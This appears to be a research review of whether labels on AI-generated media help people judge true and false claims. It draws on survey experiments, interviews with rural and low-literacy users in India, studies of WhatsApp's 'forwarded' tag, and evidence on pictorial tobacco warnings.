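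To combine the gains and losses, the researchers used sensitivity, a measure of how well people separate true claims from false ones. It equals d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means that someone accepts true and false claims equally often. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person who accepts half of all true claims would therefore accept about 32 per cent of false claims without labels and 34 per cent with them. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm overall, but there is no sign in the survey that they helped people tell true claims from false ones.

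Participants who saw wrongly applied labels used the shortcut too. Many participants suspected that the labels were unreliable. Even in the group that saw only correct labels, 67 per cent thought they had noticed unlabelled AI-made images, though there were none. Those who doubted the labels still relied on them. The labels did not change how confident people felt in their answers. About three-quarters of those who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

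Some features of the survey limit how far its results apply to ordinary browsing. Participants knew they were supposed to spot false claims, and half of the claims were false, a much higher share than in most feeds. The researchers also couldn't find enough real posts that combined a true claim with an AI-made picture, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make the claims true. Participants may have doubted some of these posts because it seemed odd to illustrate real news with a generated image.

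*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same loss of belief in true claims in a larger study, though. In two survey experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels correctly made AI-made images seem less authentic, but they also made people less likely to believe the posts and less willing to share them when the claims were true. A label could have the same effect on a true ration announcement made with a video generator.

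### What people infer from a missing label

Putting "False" on some stories made unmarked false stories more believable. Researchers found this form of false reassurance, called the implied truth effect, in fact-checking before anyone studied it with AI labels.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI labels falsely reassure people about unlabelled content. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, people who saw labels on only some content rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made pictures. But Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in either of their experiments, including in a condition where half of the AI-written headlines had no label.

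The findings may differ because the studies tested different material. Altay and Gilardi think people already assume that a person wrote an unlabelled headline. If so, a missing label would give them no new reason to trust it. But many people now wonder whether the pictures they see are real, so a missing label could settle that doubt. Both findings of false reassurance come from studies of images, and none of these experiments tested for it with video.

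Suppose that 100 clips reach the woman's phone in a month and 20 of them are fake. A third of the fakes are labelled, about the share that Rijsbosch and colleagues found among deepfakes on sensitive subjects, and none of the genuine clips are. About 93 clips then have no label, and about 13 of those are fake. An unlabelled clip therefore has a 14 per cent chance of being fake, compared with 20 per cent if there were no labels at all. The missing label should make her only slightly less suspicious, and if she treats it as proof that a clip is real, she will believe about 13 fakes.

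If a share *f* of all clips is fake and labels cover a share *c* of the fakes, the chance that an unlabelled clip is fake is *f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*). With 20 per cent fakes and 90 per cent coverage, that chance drops to about 2 per cent. Trusting unlabelled clips would then be reasonable most of the time, but it would also make people more likely to believe the few fakes that weren't labelled.

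Low coverage can cancel the benefit of labels. Suppose the woman would believe 10 of the 20 fakes without labels. With labels, she rejects the 7 fakes that carry one. If she still believes half of the other 13, she will believe about 7 fakes instead of 10. But if the missing label leads her to believe three-quarters of them, she will believe about 10, the same as without labels.

That example assumes that she rejects every labelled fake. In the survey, labelling an AI-made picture raised the share of false claims that people rejected by only 2.8 percentage points. If a third of fakes had labels and each label helped by that much, a 1.4-point rise in belief in the unlabelled fakes would cancel the gain. Effects that small are hard to detect, so false reassurance could still matter even though Altay and Gilardi did not find it.

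### Who took part in these experiments

Most of this evidence comes from people who sign up to take paid online surveys. The table shows whom the main studies sampled and whether education or digital literacy made a difference.

| Experiment | Participants | Difference by education or digital literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Over 5,100 people in five countries | Similar results at all levels of both |
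| Altay and Gilardi | 4,976 people in the US and UK, from the survey site Prolific | The analysis adjusted for age, gender and politics, but not for either |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | 7,579 Americans, from the survey marketplace Lucid | Small and inconsistent differences by digital literacy |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU, from Prolific | Only 19 people had a 10th-grade education or less |
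| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 people in Britain, from random addresses | The hypotheses did not cover either |

The two studies that looked at digital literacy found that it mattered little. But even participants with low scores had found a survey site, opened an account, read the instructions and answered pages of written questions. Comparing them with more skilled participants provides little evidence about someone who bought her first phone last month.

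Researchers also screened out people who read poorly, though usually not on purpose. Altay and Gilardi hid an instruction in a paragraph telling participants to type "I pay attention". This checks attention among people who read easily, but it also tests reading ability. Only one of the 1,976 people recruited for the first experiment failed, which suggests that nearly all of them read fluently.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers who had completed more than 50 surveys on Prolific, and they discarded one discussion group because the two people who turned up did not speak English well enough. About 61 per cent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. This screening was sensible for a study of social media users in general, but it left almost nobody with low literacy and probably no first-time internet users.

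Lucid's panel is broader. Wittenberg and colleagues set quotas to match the US population on age, gender, race and region, though not on education. They removed everyone who failed two simple attention checks, about 18 per cent of those who agreed to take part in the first experiment and 23 per cent in the second. Many were probably clicking at random to collect the payment, but some may have had trouble reading the questions, and the checks do not separate the two groups.

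Wang and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by recruiting their panel from random addresses and weighting the answers to represent the British public. Their sample is the best guide to how a label affects an average adult in a rich country. However, the survey was online, and participants had to read a news article before they reached the label, which was also a written sentence, so adults who could not do that had little chance of affecting the result.

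Labels could have smaller or larger effects on people outside these samples. People who cannot read "AI-generated" will not lower their belief because of it, so the average effect may be closer to zero. But the British participants who read an explanation of generative AI penalised the labelled article less than those who did not. A newcomer who has never heard the term and learns from a relative that a clip "is AI" might therefore distrust it more than the participants did, even if the clip is true.

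## What do low-literacy and first-time users make of labels and fake video?

No published study, at least in English, seems to have tested whether first-time internet users or people with low literacy understand AI labels, or whether the labels change what they believe. The evidence on how they might react is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from interviews about fake videos, an experiment that compared video with text, and studies of the "forwarded" tag on WhatsApp messages.

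The closest work on AI labels themselves is *Signals of Provenance* (2025), which interviewed sighted people and people who were blind or had low vision about AI-generated content on several platforms. The researchers encouraged participants to review signs of AI origin, such as descriptions, comments and AI labels, and asked where and when these signs should appear. Like the woman with the forwarded clip, a blind person can't read the letters on the screen. But a blind person who uses a screen reader can hear the label, and probably knows what "AI" means. Research with blind users can therefore help show whether a label works when read aloud, but not whether a newcomer would understand it.

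Research on this subject can easily miss the people it is about, as a survey in Bangladesh shows. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wasi, Priti and colleagues, 2025) was meant to study deepfakes in places with limited technology and low media literacy, but 98.6 per cent of its 73 respondents had higher education, 90 per cent were students, and only one lived in a rural area. Most respondents knew something about deepfakes, but the survey provides very little evidence about what Bangladeshi villagers know.

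### What people mean by a fake video

The most useful interviews are in *It Matches My Worldview* (Shahid, Kamath and colleagues, 2022). In July and August 2021, the researchers spoke to 36 social media users in India, 15 in cities and 21 in northern villages. A few hours before each interview, they sent the participant four ten-second clips in Hindi over WhatsApp. One was a genuine video of the film star Shah Rukh Khan, and the other three were deepfakes the researchers had made. Two changed the lip movements of a famous cricketer and a well-known actor to match new speech, and the third put a different face on a television news anchor. The speech in all four was bland, so participants could not judge the clips by what people said in them.

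Only one of the 36 participants sorted all four clips correctly, even though the researchers told them that some were fake. If everyone had guessed at random, about two would have got all four right. About a third thought all four were real, and nearly a quarter thought the real one was fake.

Participants also had different ideas of what "fake" means. Many thought of staged or scripted material, such as pranks, memes and astrological predictions. About a quarter mentioned rumours and unverified claims, including the claim in one video that a boy had died after a Covid vaccination. Almost a third mentioned real footage with a misleading story attached. Some villagers did not know that fake videos existed, and most of the newest users tended to believe almost anything they saw online. A 40-year-old village woman said she never received fake videos because only her personal contacts had her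 number.

More than three-quarters of participants were unaware of deepfakes, and only four had any earlier knowledge of them. According to the paper's abstract, most users did not know about digitally manipulated videos and thought a video was fake only if its information was inaccurate. This seems to conflict with the body of the paper, which reports that 23 of the 36 participants defined fake videos as digitally modified. Those participants talked about replaced voices, swapped faces and deleted scenes, and they expected the results to look clumsy. A more cautious reading is that most participants knew about crude editing, but few knew that software could make a convincing video of someone saying words they never said.

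Even clumsy fake videos didn't always make people suspicious. Many villagers blamed glitches, blurred frames and mismatched sound on a poor connection, which is usually a sensible explanation on a slow network. Participants also paid more attention to the voice and the message than to the picture, and none of the villagers used online resources to check a video they doubted.

The sample was better educated than the paper's emphasis on low-resource communities suggests. The participant table lists a degree for 28 of the 36 people, although according to the text, about half of the villagers had less than 12 years of schooling. The table lists only five people who had used a smartphone for about a year. The researchers did not test anyone's reading or show anyone an AI label. The interviews are good evidence of how some Indian users thought about fake video in 2021, but they don't show how common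 each view was, and they include few people like the woman with the minister's video.

### Why a process label can miss the point

When the woman watches the minister, she probably wants to know whether the ration is really ending and whether her cousin would send her something untrue. She can't learn either from the letters "AI", which only indicate how someone made the pictures.

For the label to give a viewer a reason to doubt a video, she needs to know that software can make a real person appear to say something he never said. She also has to realize that a clip of a minister speaking therefore doesn't prove that he spoke. Participants in the experiments on general samples seem to have known this, and often went too far, treating "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim was false. Many of the people Shahid and colleagues interviewed did not know it. To them, "made with AI" might just describe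 the equipment used, like the make of the camera.

A viewer who thinks fake videos are staged ones could read the label correctly and still feel reassured. If a clip appears to show a minister and not an actor, she would consider it real.

Even if a harm label warned her not to trust the announcement, she might still believe it because she trusts her cousin. For *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji and Bhat ran focus groups with literate and illiterate users in four large Indian states in 2019. Participants repeatedly said that who sent a message was one of the most important factors in whether they forwarded it. They accepted even implausible or fake-looking messages from senders they trusted. Those who doubted a message often did not report it, out of respect for the sender.

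Some people forward messages they doubt. A 35-year-old village teacher told Shahid and colleagues that she would share a fake video if it matched her worldview. *Fighting Fake News* (2019), by the Indian non-profit Digital Empowerment Foundation, describes workshops the foundation ran in 2018 and 2019, where some participants said they forwarded doubtful messages because sharing cost nothing or because the message might be true. Even a label these people understood might not change what they share.

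Banaji and Bhat concluded that prejudice and ideology, more than ignorance or digital illiteracy, explain most of the misinformation that helps to form violent mobs in India. In their account, technologically literate Hindu men from upper and middle castes were more likely to share it than women, rural people, Muslims and members of lower castes, particularly those with little technological skill. Labels that newcomers could understand might therefore protect them but do little to slow the spread of such material.

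### Do rural users know about AI now?

Shahid and colleagues did their interviews more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so their findings on awareness may be out of date. Two newer accounts from India give very different impressions.

Head Held High Foundation's *Insights into Bharat's AI Generation* (2026) reports a survey of 3,005 people aged 18 to 29, mainly in small towns and semi-rural areas. Of these, 91 per cent knew of ChatGPT, 86 per cent had used it, and 55 per cent used AI almost every day. Only 3 per cent had not heard of any AI tool.

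In *Rural India Is Ready For AI, But Is AI?*, Moola describes a two-day workshop with 37 young women at a residential college in Telangana. Most were the first in their families to go to college, and many came from tribal communities. Only a handful had heard of ChatGPT, and none had used it on their own. Some said they knew about AI but later confused it with Google or YouTube, and others repeated examples the trainers had just given. A viewer who confuses AI with Google or YouTube could think an "AI" label on a video names the service it came from.

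Access to phones probably explains more of the gap than region does. The college restricts phone use, and many of its students shared a phone with their families at home. Region does not fully explain the gap, because the larger survey also included young people in Telangana. Of its respondents, 59 per cent were students, and only 22 per cent had left school at or before the 10th grade. It found that AI is familiar to young Indians with a fair amount of schooling, but it left out everyone over 29 and probably almost everyone who cannot read.

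Someone who uses a chatbot for homework may still not know that AI can fabricate a video. Respondents to Head Held High Foundation's survey used AI mostly to answer study questions, prepare for exams and work on languages. Only 18 per cent had heard of a dedicated image generator such as Midjourney, although some must have known that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can also make pictures. The survey had no questions about deepfakes. A student who thinks of AI as a tutor might see the label on the minister's video as a sign of quality. That is speculation, and many respondents had at least learned that AI makes mistakes, since 39 per cent said their worst experience with it was a wrong or misleading answer.

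The students in Telangana learned quickly. On the first day they typed exam-style questions, and by the second they were asking about scholarships, health and careers in ways that fitted their own lives. They started at a low level because they had had so little contact with AI. However, they could all read and had trainers beside them.

### Is video harder to doubt than text?

A newcomer who doesn't know how AI works might still doubt a false story because it sounds wrong. A field experiment in and around Delhi and Patna tested whether the story's format makes a difference. Researchers showed 180 people in cities and villages one of three false stories as a WhatsApp message, in text, audio or video. One story was about rice made from plastic, another about a supposed terrorist posing as a clothes seller, and the third about the politician Arvind Kejriwal asking for votes while drunk (someone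 had slowed down the sound to make him slur). Each person then rated how credible the story was and how willing they were to share it, both on seven-point scales.

| Format | Credibility | Willingness to share with family | Thought the story was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 4.58 | 4.37 | 58% |
| Audio | 3.94 | 3.65 | 48% |
| Text | 3.87 | 3.58 | 33% |

People found the video clearly more credible than the audio or the text. The effect on sharing was weaker and only just reached statistical significance for family members. When researchers asked why people believed the story, 26 per cent of those who watched the video mentioned how real it seemed, compared with 10 per cent for audio and 15 per cent for text. One person said they had watched the plastic rice being made.

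People with little interest in the subject found the video most credible, while those who considered it important gave higher ratings to text and audio. The woman who depends on the food ration would presumably care a lot about the minister's announcement, so the experiment doesn't suggest that she would find a video of it especially credible. The finding is more worrying for clips that people half-watch while scrolling.

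The researchers expected villagers to be more susceptible to video than city dwellers but found no such difference. They had only about ten people for each combination of story, format and location, so they could easily have missed one. Almost all participants had at least a secondary education, and only three had stopped at primary school. The experiment therefore can't show how video affects people who cannot read.

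Survey answers from the Digital Empowerment Foundation workshops support the same conclusion, though less strongly. When asked which kind of news they found easiest to believe, 42 per cent of participants chose video, 39 per cent text, 15 per cent images and 3 per cent audio. Several thought videos were much harder to doctor than photographs. That was reasonable in 2019, but video generators have since made it dangerous to assume.

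Villagers are not necessarily trusting, either. *Rural Indians Don't Trust Messages on WhatsApp Blindly* (Choudhary, 2018), a Hindustan Times article, reported a survey of 1,018 rural WhatsApp users by the same foundation. Only 8 per cent gave information on WhatsApp the highest score for trust, and almost 70 per cent gave it five or less out of ten. However, people may describe themselves as more sceptical than they are, and someone who doubts WhatsApp in general may still believe what a particular cousin sends.

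### Icons, voices and other people

Many people who cannot read still use their phones every day. According to the Digital Empowerment Foundation, people in India with little or no formal literacy use messaging apps to keep in touch with relatives, and voice calls, video calls and emojis make this easier. The foundation also describes a villager in Uttar Pradesh who returned his new smartphone a few hours after buying it. He thought it was broken because he couldn't find the WhatsApp icon.

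Text-free interfaces make use of this ability to learn symbols. Indrani Medhi and colleagues designed software for people in India who could not read, with drawings and recorded speech instead of written menus, so that they could look for work or send money. Users of such programs already have a goal, and the pictures help them reach it. The man in Uttar Pradesh knew the WhatsApp icon because he wanted to use the app. An AI label does not open anything the woman wants, so she has less reason to learn what it looks like. She also would not learn from a drawing alone that videos can be fabricated.

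Speech avoids the reading problem but has problems of its own. In Moola's interviews with ten village video-makers and their mentors, most preferred to type to ChatGPT in Hindi and seldom used voice, because the software misheard them or struggled with their dialect. Among the young people surveyed by Head Held High Foundation, 77 per cent typed to AI and 23 per cent spoke to it. But these people can write, and they were using software that had to recognise their speech. Users only have to listen to a spoken label, so these findings don't count against spoken labels, although the label would still have to be in the right language and dialect.

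Other people are often the most important help these users have. In 2025, 18 per cent of India's internet users went online through someone else's phone, and nearly 80 per cent of those users lived in rural areas, according to Manifest's *61% internet users in India consumed short-video content in 2025*. Sharing a phone often means that someone is nearby to explain what is on it. But if an app explains its AI label only once, when the symbol first appears, the phone's owner may dismiss the explanation before a relative who borrows the phone sees a labelled video.

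Three of the women Shahid and colleagues interviewed often showed suspicious videos to their husbands or brothers, who they felt had more digital and worldly experience. That only helps with videos that already seem suspicious. For other videos, a label could be useful even to a woman who cannot explain it, if she has learned to treat the symbol as a reason to ask someone.

The helper may be wrong, though. For *Accost, Accede, or Amplify*, Varanasi, Pal and Vashistha (2022) interviewed people in rural and urban India about Covid misinformation on WhatsApp. They found that villagers with higher social status heavily influenced how marginalised people saw and responded to it. If the most respected man in the village decides that "AI" on the minister's video means "All India", many of his neighbours may accept that.

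### The "forwarded" tag on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has shown a similar small label to a huge number of people since July 2018, when it began to mark forwarded messages. *Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?* (Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company first tested the tag in India, after village mobs had killed several men over false rumours about child kidnappers. The tag is the word "Forwarded" and an arrow. Two arrows mean that the message has passed through a chain of at least five forwards.

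Like a process label, WhatsApp's forwarding tag describes how a message reached the reader and leaves open whether it is true. It is easier to apply than an AI label because WhatsApp can add it whenever someone presses the forward button, without having to detect anything. People avoid it mainly by copying and pasting. WhatsApp's built-in notices may also be missing from unofficial versions of the app, which Banaji and Bhat found were popular with younger Indian users because they kept features such as mass forwarding.

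The best figures on awareness in India come from workshops that the Digital Empowerment Foundation ran jointly with WhatsApp between September 2018 and March 2019. Of 3,138 participants, 49 per cent said they knew what the tag meant, 30 per cent didn't know it existed, and about 21 per cent were unsure. Most participants were students (55 per cent) or police (29 per cent). Nobody checked whether those who said they knew the meaning were right, so 49 per cent is probably too high even for this group.

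Later studies asked people what they thought the tag meant. Tandoc and colleagues, with funding from WhatsApp, interviewed 64 users in Singapore individually or in groups. Some understood that the sender had not written the message and became more careful. Others took the tag as proof that nobody had changed the message since it was written. One participant thought two arrows made a message more reliable because more people had forwarded it. Others thought the tag meant that the sender had made no effort, or that they, the recipients, were among the people worth informing.

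The same researchers ran an online experiment with 266 people, 60 per cent of whom had a university degree. Although people interpreted the tag in contradictory ways, it had a small average effect in the intended direction, lowering the credibility of a message from 3.47 to 3.27 on a seven-point scale. The average may hide people who trusted the message more because of the tag.

In Britain, Natalie-Anne Hall and colleagues at Loughborough University interviewed 102 users of messaging apps and found similarly mixed reactions to WhatsApp's tags on forwarded messages. Some saw no meaning in the tags, some associated them with inappropriate jokes or irrelevant content, and others thought a message that had passed through many conversations must be important. Those who connected the tags with misinformation already knew why WhatsApp had introduced them.

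The team then surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. The Everyday Misinformation Project's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024) reports that only about 10 per cent of messaging users understood the tags as WhatsApp intended. A similar share took them as a sign of accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant content. About half did not remember seeing the tags, did not know what they meant or were unsure. The most common misinterpretation was that they marked viral entertainment, such as jokes and videos. Older people and people with less formal education were less familiar with the tags and less likely to know how to interpret them, while younger people were more likely to misinterpret them.

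The 10 per cent figure comes from answers to the question "what do these labels indicate that the message potentially contains?" A person who knew that "forwarded" means "passed on" could still give an answer that counted as wrong. The question tested whether people drew the conclusion that WhatsApp wanted them to draw, which is harder than understanding the word. The result can't be compared with the 49 per cent in India, who only had to say that they knew what the tag meant.

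That conclusion is also not always correct. *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp*, by Garimella, Nayak and colleagues, studied messages from 164 WhatsApp groups in a village in Jharkhand, collected in the summer of 2023 with the consent of 31 male members. The researchers classified all 604 messages that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times". Just over a quarter contained misinformation, and none contained a fact-check. A villager who ignored every message with that label would have avoided a lot of falsehoods, but most of the messages he ignored would not have contained misinformation.

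### What carries over from Britain

The British studies show that people can read a label easily and still not know what to do with it. This is probably true in India and elsewhere too, since interviewees in Singapore interpreted labels in some of the same contradictory ways. Plain labels such as "Forwarded" or "Made with AI" describe what happened, but readers have to work out for themselves why it matters. Translating the labels or reading them aloud would not explain that.

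The British survey's percentages cannot be applied to low-literacy users in India. People interpret a tag partly by the messages they usually see it on. British users who receive mostly jokes with two arrows will associate the arrows with jokes, while in the Jharkhand groups much of the viral content was about national politics. Indians also had more reason to know what the tag was for, because WhatsApp introduced it after killings that made national news. Less formal education in Britain also does not mean low literacy, since most British adults who left school early can read the word "Forwarded". The survey gives a reason to expect worse results among people who cannot read, but it cannot be used to estimate how much worse.

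"Forwarded" is also easier to understand than "AI-generated". Anyone who uses WhatsApp has probably forwarded a message, while few first-time users have made a video with AI. But AI gets far more publicity than message forwarding ever did, and young people who have made such a video may understand the AI label at once.

The British researchers offer five principles for warnings on messaging apps: don't rely on description alone, make people stop and reflect, publicise what the warning is for, consider the social setting, and combine technical features with efforts to help people work together against misinformation. The first principle would mean telling people plainly that a message might be false. That suits a tag meant to fight rumours, but it would cast unfair doubt on true announcements made with AI. A fairer warning for AI video would be that the event shown may never have happened.

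Making people stop could also work badly for someone who cannot read. If a written warning covered the minister's video until the woman tapped a button, she would notice the warning but learn only which button dismissed it. Publicity looks more promising, because the interviewees who understood the tags had learned their purpose elsewhere. The woman would have to hear about AI labels on the radio, on television or from her nephew.

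## What do tobacco warnings show about pictures and text?

Publicity could teach the woman what an AI label means, but she would need less of it if the label were a picture she could understand without explanation. Tobacco warnings are the largest test of that idea. Over more than two decades, governments have added pictures of diseased mouths, lungs and feet to packs that used to carry only written warnings, and researchers have measured how smokers responded.

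### From small print to large pictures

Early tobacco warnings were usually a line or two of text on the side of the pack. US packs in 2013 still carried text warnings dating from 1984, in small type and colours that blended into the design (Cantrell, Vallone and colleagues, *Impact of Tobacco-Related Health Warning Labels across Socioeconomic, Race and Ethnic Groups*, 2013). Warnings appeared in Laos in 1993, also on the side of the pack, and at least one local brand printed its warning in English (Sychareun, Hansana and colleagues, *Perceptions and acceptability of pictorial health warning labels vs text only*, 2015).

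The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization treaty, came into force in 2005. Under Article 11, warnings should cover at least half of a pack's main surfaces and must cover at least 30 per cent, and they may include pictures. Later guidelines describe pictorial warnings as "far more effective" than text. The guidelines favour pictures partly because someone who cannot read a sentence about mouth cancer can still see a photograph of a tumour.

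By 2015, 77 countries and jurisdictions had adopted pictorial warnings, and by 2021 more than 120 countries had. In the United States, Congress ordered them in 2009, but lawsuits by tobacco companies were still delaying them in 2021.

Governments that added pictures to tobacco warnings often also made the warnings larger, moved them to the front of the pack and introduced other tobacco policies at about the same time. If smokers then responded more strongly, the pictures may have been only part of the reason.

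### What pictures change in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of pictures from the effects of other policies. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments that compared pictorial warnings with text-only ones. They included 33,613 participants in 16 countries. The table shows some of the results as *d*, the difference in average scores between the two kinds of warning, measured in standard deviations. A positive number favours pictures.

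| What researchers measured | Effect of pictures compared with text (*d*) | Results combined |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the warning caught people's attention | 0.79 | 6 |
| Memory of the warning's words | −0.03 | 5 |
| Fear, disgust and other negative emotions | 0.54 | 11 |
| Belief that smoking is likely to cause harm | 0.02 | 8 |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 | 8 |

If intentions follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a pictorial warning intended to quit more strongly than about 71 per cent of those who saw only text. But the pictures barely changed how likely people thought smoking was to harm them. Most participants had presumably heard that smoking is dangerous, so the pictures made a familiar fact more vivid without adding a new one. Noar and colleagues also suggest that the studies may have measured risk beliefs badly or shown the warnings too briefly to change those beliefs.

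Pictures did not help people remember the words either. In a Malaysian test reported in *Impact of the New Malaysian Cigarette Pack Warnings on Smokers' Awareness*, smokers who saw new pictorial warnings thought more about harm and quitting than those who saw text, but they were no more likely to read the warnings closely. Pictures may attract attention without getting people to read the text beside them.

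In the experiments, pictures also made people more irritated at being told what to do (*d* = 0.50), an unwanted reaction that psychologists call reactance.

These figures come from fairly artificial conditions. Most participants saw each warning once, often on a computer screen, and all but one of the 37 studies questioned them only immediately afterwards. Only one study measured smoking behaviour. In 16 studies, the pictorial and text-only warnings also had different wording, which may partly explain their results. The results on attention and intention varied widely between studies. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a review of persuasion research, left this meta-analysis out because the only outcome with more than ten results was negative emotion.

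Warnings can teach people about less familiar harms. Reid, Mutti-Packer and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Health Warnings on Beliefs about the Health Effects*, showed about 4,500 adult smokers and teenagers in China, India, Bangladesh and South Korea warnings on two of 15 topics, then asked them which of 12 health effects smoking causes. In India, the odds of saying that smoking causes gangrene were four times as high among people who had just seen gangrene warnings as among those who hadn't. In South Korea, they were more than nine times as high. Warnings about lung cancer made no detectable difference in any of the four countries, probably because most people already knew that smoking causes it.

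Each person saw a text-only version of the warning as well as four or five pictures, so the experiment doesn't show what people learned from the pictures alone. It does suggest that people can learn a simple new fact from a warning and remember it, at least for the length of an interview.

### What smokers do

Noel Brewer and colleagues tested warnings on smokers' own packs. From September 2014 to August 2015, they recruited adult smokers in North Carolina and California, who brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes each week for four weeks. The researchers put pictorial warnings on the top half of the front and back of some smokers' packs and text warnings on the side of other smokers' packs, according to *Social Interactions as a Source of Information about E-Cigarettes*, which used data from the trial.

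*The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, reports that smokers with pictorial warnings were more likely to try to quit during the trial. They also gave up individual cigarettes more often, thought more about the harms and had more conversations about quitting. A 2019 paper by Brewer's group, covering 2,149 smokers, found that pictures changed almost none of the beliefs or attitudes it measured. Together with the meta-analysis, this suggests that pictures prompt smokers to act on what they already believe.

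The trial was a fair test of replacing the text warnings on the side of American cigarette packs with large pictures. It could not show how much of the effect came from the images themselves, because they were also larger and more prominently placed than the text. Attempts to quit also don't always succeed.

A later trial measured smoking itself and found little change. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, participants answered questions by text message and bought their cigarettes through the study in one of three packs: their usual American pack, a plain pack without branding, or a pack with Australian warning pictures of a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby and throat cancer.

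Thoughts of quitting increased in all three groups, but the increase was about half a standard deviation larger among people with the pictures than among those with their usual packs. Those with the pictures also began to rate their cigarettes as less satisfying. After three months, however, 5.5 per cent of them had gone 30 days without smoking, compared with 4.7 per cent of those with their usual packs. Daily consumption had fallen by about two cigarettes in every group, and saliva tests also showed no difference between the groups.

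Pictures may still affect quitting. Only 16 people in the trial quit, so the odds of quitting with pictures could have been anywhere from a third of the odds with ordinary packs to almost four times as high. Strong and colleagues also chose people who did not plan to quit, whereas Brewer's group recruited current smokers more generally and counted attempts to quit.

Smokers report a similar gap between thought and action. In *A comparative perception and impact of pictorial warnings on cigarette packaging*, 28 per cent of 189 Malaysian smokers said they frequently considered quitting when they saw the pictures, but 41 per cent said the pictures never stopped them from smoking.

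### Do pictures help people with less schooling more?

If pictures mainly help people who struggle with text, they should narrow the gap between people with more and less education. Cantrell and colleagues tested this in September 2011 with 3,371 American smokers. Each person saw an on-screen plain pack with one of nine warnings, either as text alone or as the same text with a picture. Both versions covered the same half of the pack, so size and position could not explain any difference. The table gives the text-only result first, then the result for text with a picture.

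| Education | Attention score (1 to 5) | Found the pack believable | Likely to try to quit within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 2.18 → 2.85 | 53% → 64% | 36% → 39% |
| Some college | 2.21 → 2.81 | 50% → 57% | 38% → 49% |
| College degree or more | 2.23 → 2.88 | 52% → 60% | 47% → 50% |

The researchers expected pictures to have a larger advantage among people with less education or income, but they found no significant difference. Pictures raised every group's attention scores by about the same amount. The effect on quitting came closest to differing significantly by education (*p* = 0.057), but the middle group gained the most. Pictures therefore helped less educated smokers but did not narrow the gap between them and other smokers.

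Pictures also had little room to narrow the gap in attention between education groups. People with the least schooling gave the text warning almost the same attention score as graduates did, probably because nearly all of them could read it. They had joined online panels and answered a survey of up to 20 minutes in English, so "high school or less" is a poor measure of low literacy.

Cantrell and colleagues cite one study in which pictures may have had more effect on people with less schooling. That study, by Thrasher and colleagues (2010), compared Brazil, Uruguay and Mexico. In the only country with graphic pictures, less educated smokers were more likely than others to say the warnings made them think about risks and quitting. The survey was taken at one point in time, so other differences between the countries could explain the result.

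Text warnings can also fail people who read well. In 2018, Japanese packs had text warnings on 30 per cent of the front and back. Chung-Hall, Fong and colleagues found in *Effectiveness of Text-Only Cigarette Health Warnings in Japan* (2020) that only 30 per cent of smokers noticed the warnings often or very often, and 2.7 per cent said the warnings made them a lot more likely to quit. Neither figure differed by education.

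Studies in poorer Asian countries are more relevant to people with low literacy, though they mostly asked for opinions. Mia, Talukder and colleagues (2021) interviewed 400 low-income people in industrial parts of Dhaka, Bangladesh, for *Effects of Graphic Health Warning on Tobacco Packs*. Nearly a quarter had no formal education, and only 37 per cent could clearly read the text on the new packs with pictures. About 72 per cent said pictorial warnings were easier to understand.

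This fits the case for pictures, but nobody checked what the participants thought the pictures meant. Participants may also have been too ready to agree, since 99 per cent said the pictures clearly showed the harms and 91 per cent said the same of the text warnings.

Sychareun and colleagues surveyed 1,360 people in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, in 2008, before the country had pictorial warnings. After seeing mock packs, 82 per cent thought pictures would convey the health effects better than text, but 56 per cent thought they would do more to encourage quitting. Only 1.3 per cent of the sample had never been to school.

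Surveys that ask people to compare picture and text warnings probably exaggerate the advantage of pictures. In the meta-analysis, pictures had a much larger advantage when each person saw both kinds of warning (*d* = 1.37) than when each person saw only one kind (*d* = 0.51). These figures are for ratings of how well a warning motivates people to avoid smoking.

*A Qualitative Study of Pictorial Health Warnings on Malaysian Cigarette Packs* (Hamzah, Saub and Marhazlinda, 2021) tested understanding more directly, by showing 24 adults in focus groups the 12 pictures then in use. Participants easily understood the pictures of mouth cancer because smoke enters the mouth, and they recognised one of the lung pictures from school lessons. But one person saw "lace" in a picture of lung cancer, and some thought the gangrenous foot showed a complication of diabetes because they could not see how smoke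 would reach a foot.

Most of these participants had been to college or university, and half of the pictures had been on packs for a decade. The participants could see that the foot was diseased, but they didn't know how smoking could have caused it. The study included too few people with little schooling to show whether they would find the pictures harder to understand, although the participants expected illiterate people to struggle.

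None of the three studies in Bangladesh, Laos and Malaysia tested whether pictures narrowed a gap between people with more and less education. Cantrell and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that question, and its pictures increased the warnings' effect about equally in every group.

### India's scorpion

India's 2003 tobacco law called for pictorial warnings on cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, which people chew, sniff or rub on their teeth and gums. *An examination of the effectiveness of health warning labels* (Gravely, Fong and colleagues, 2016) reports that pressure from the tobacco industry delayed and weakened the warnings for years. When they appeared on smokeless tobacco in May 2009, the picture was a scorpion, which did not show the harm tobacco causes. It covered 40 per cent of the front of the packet.

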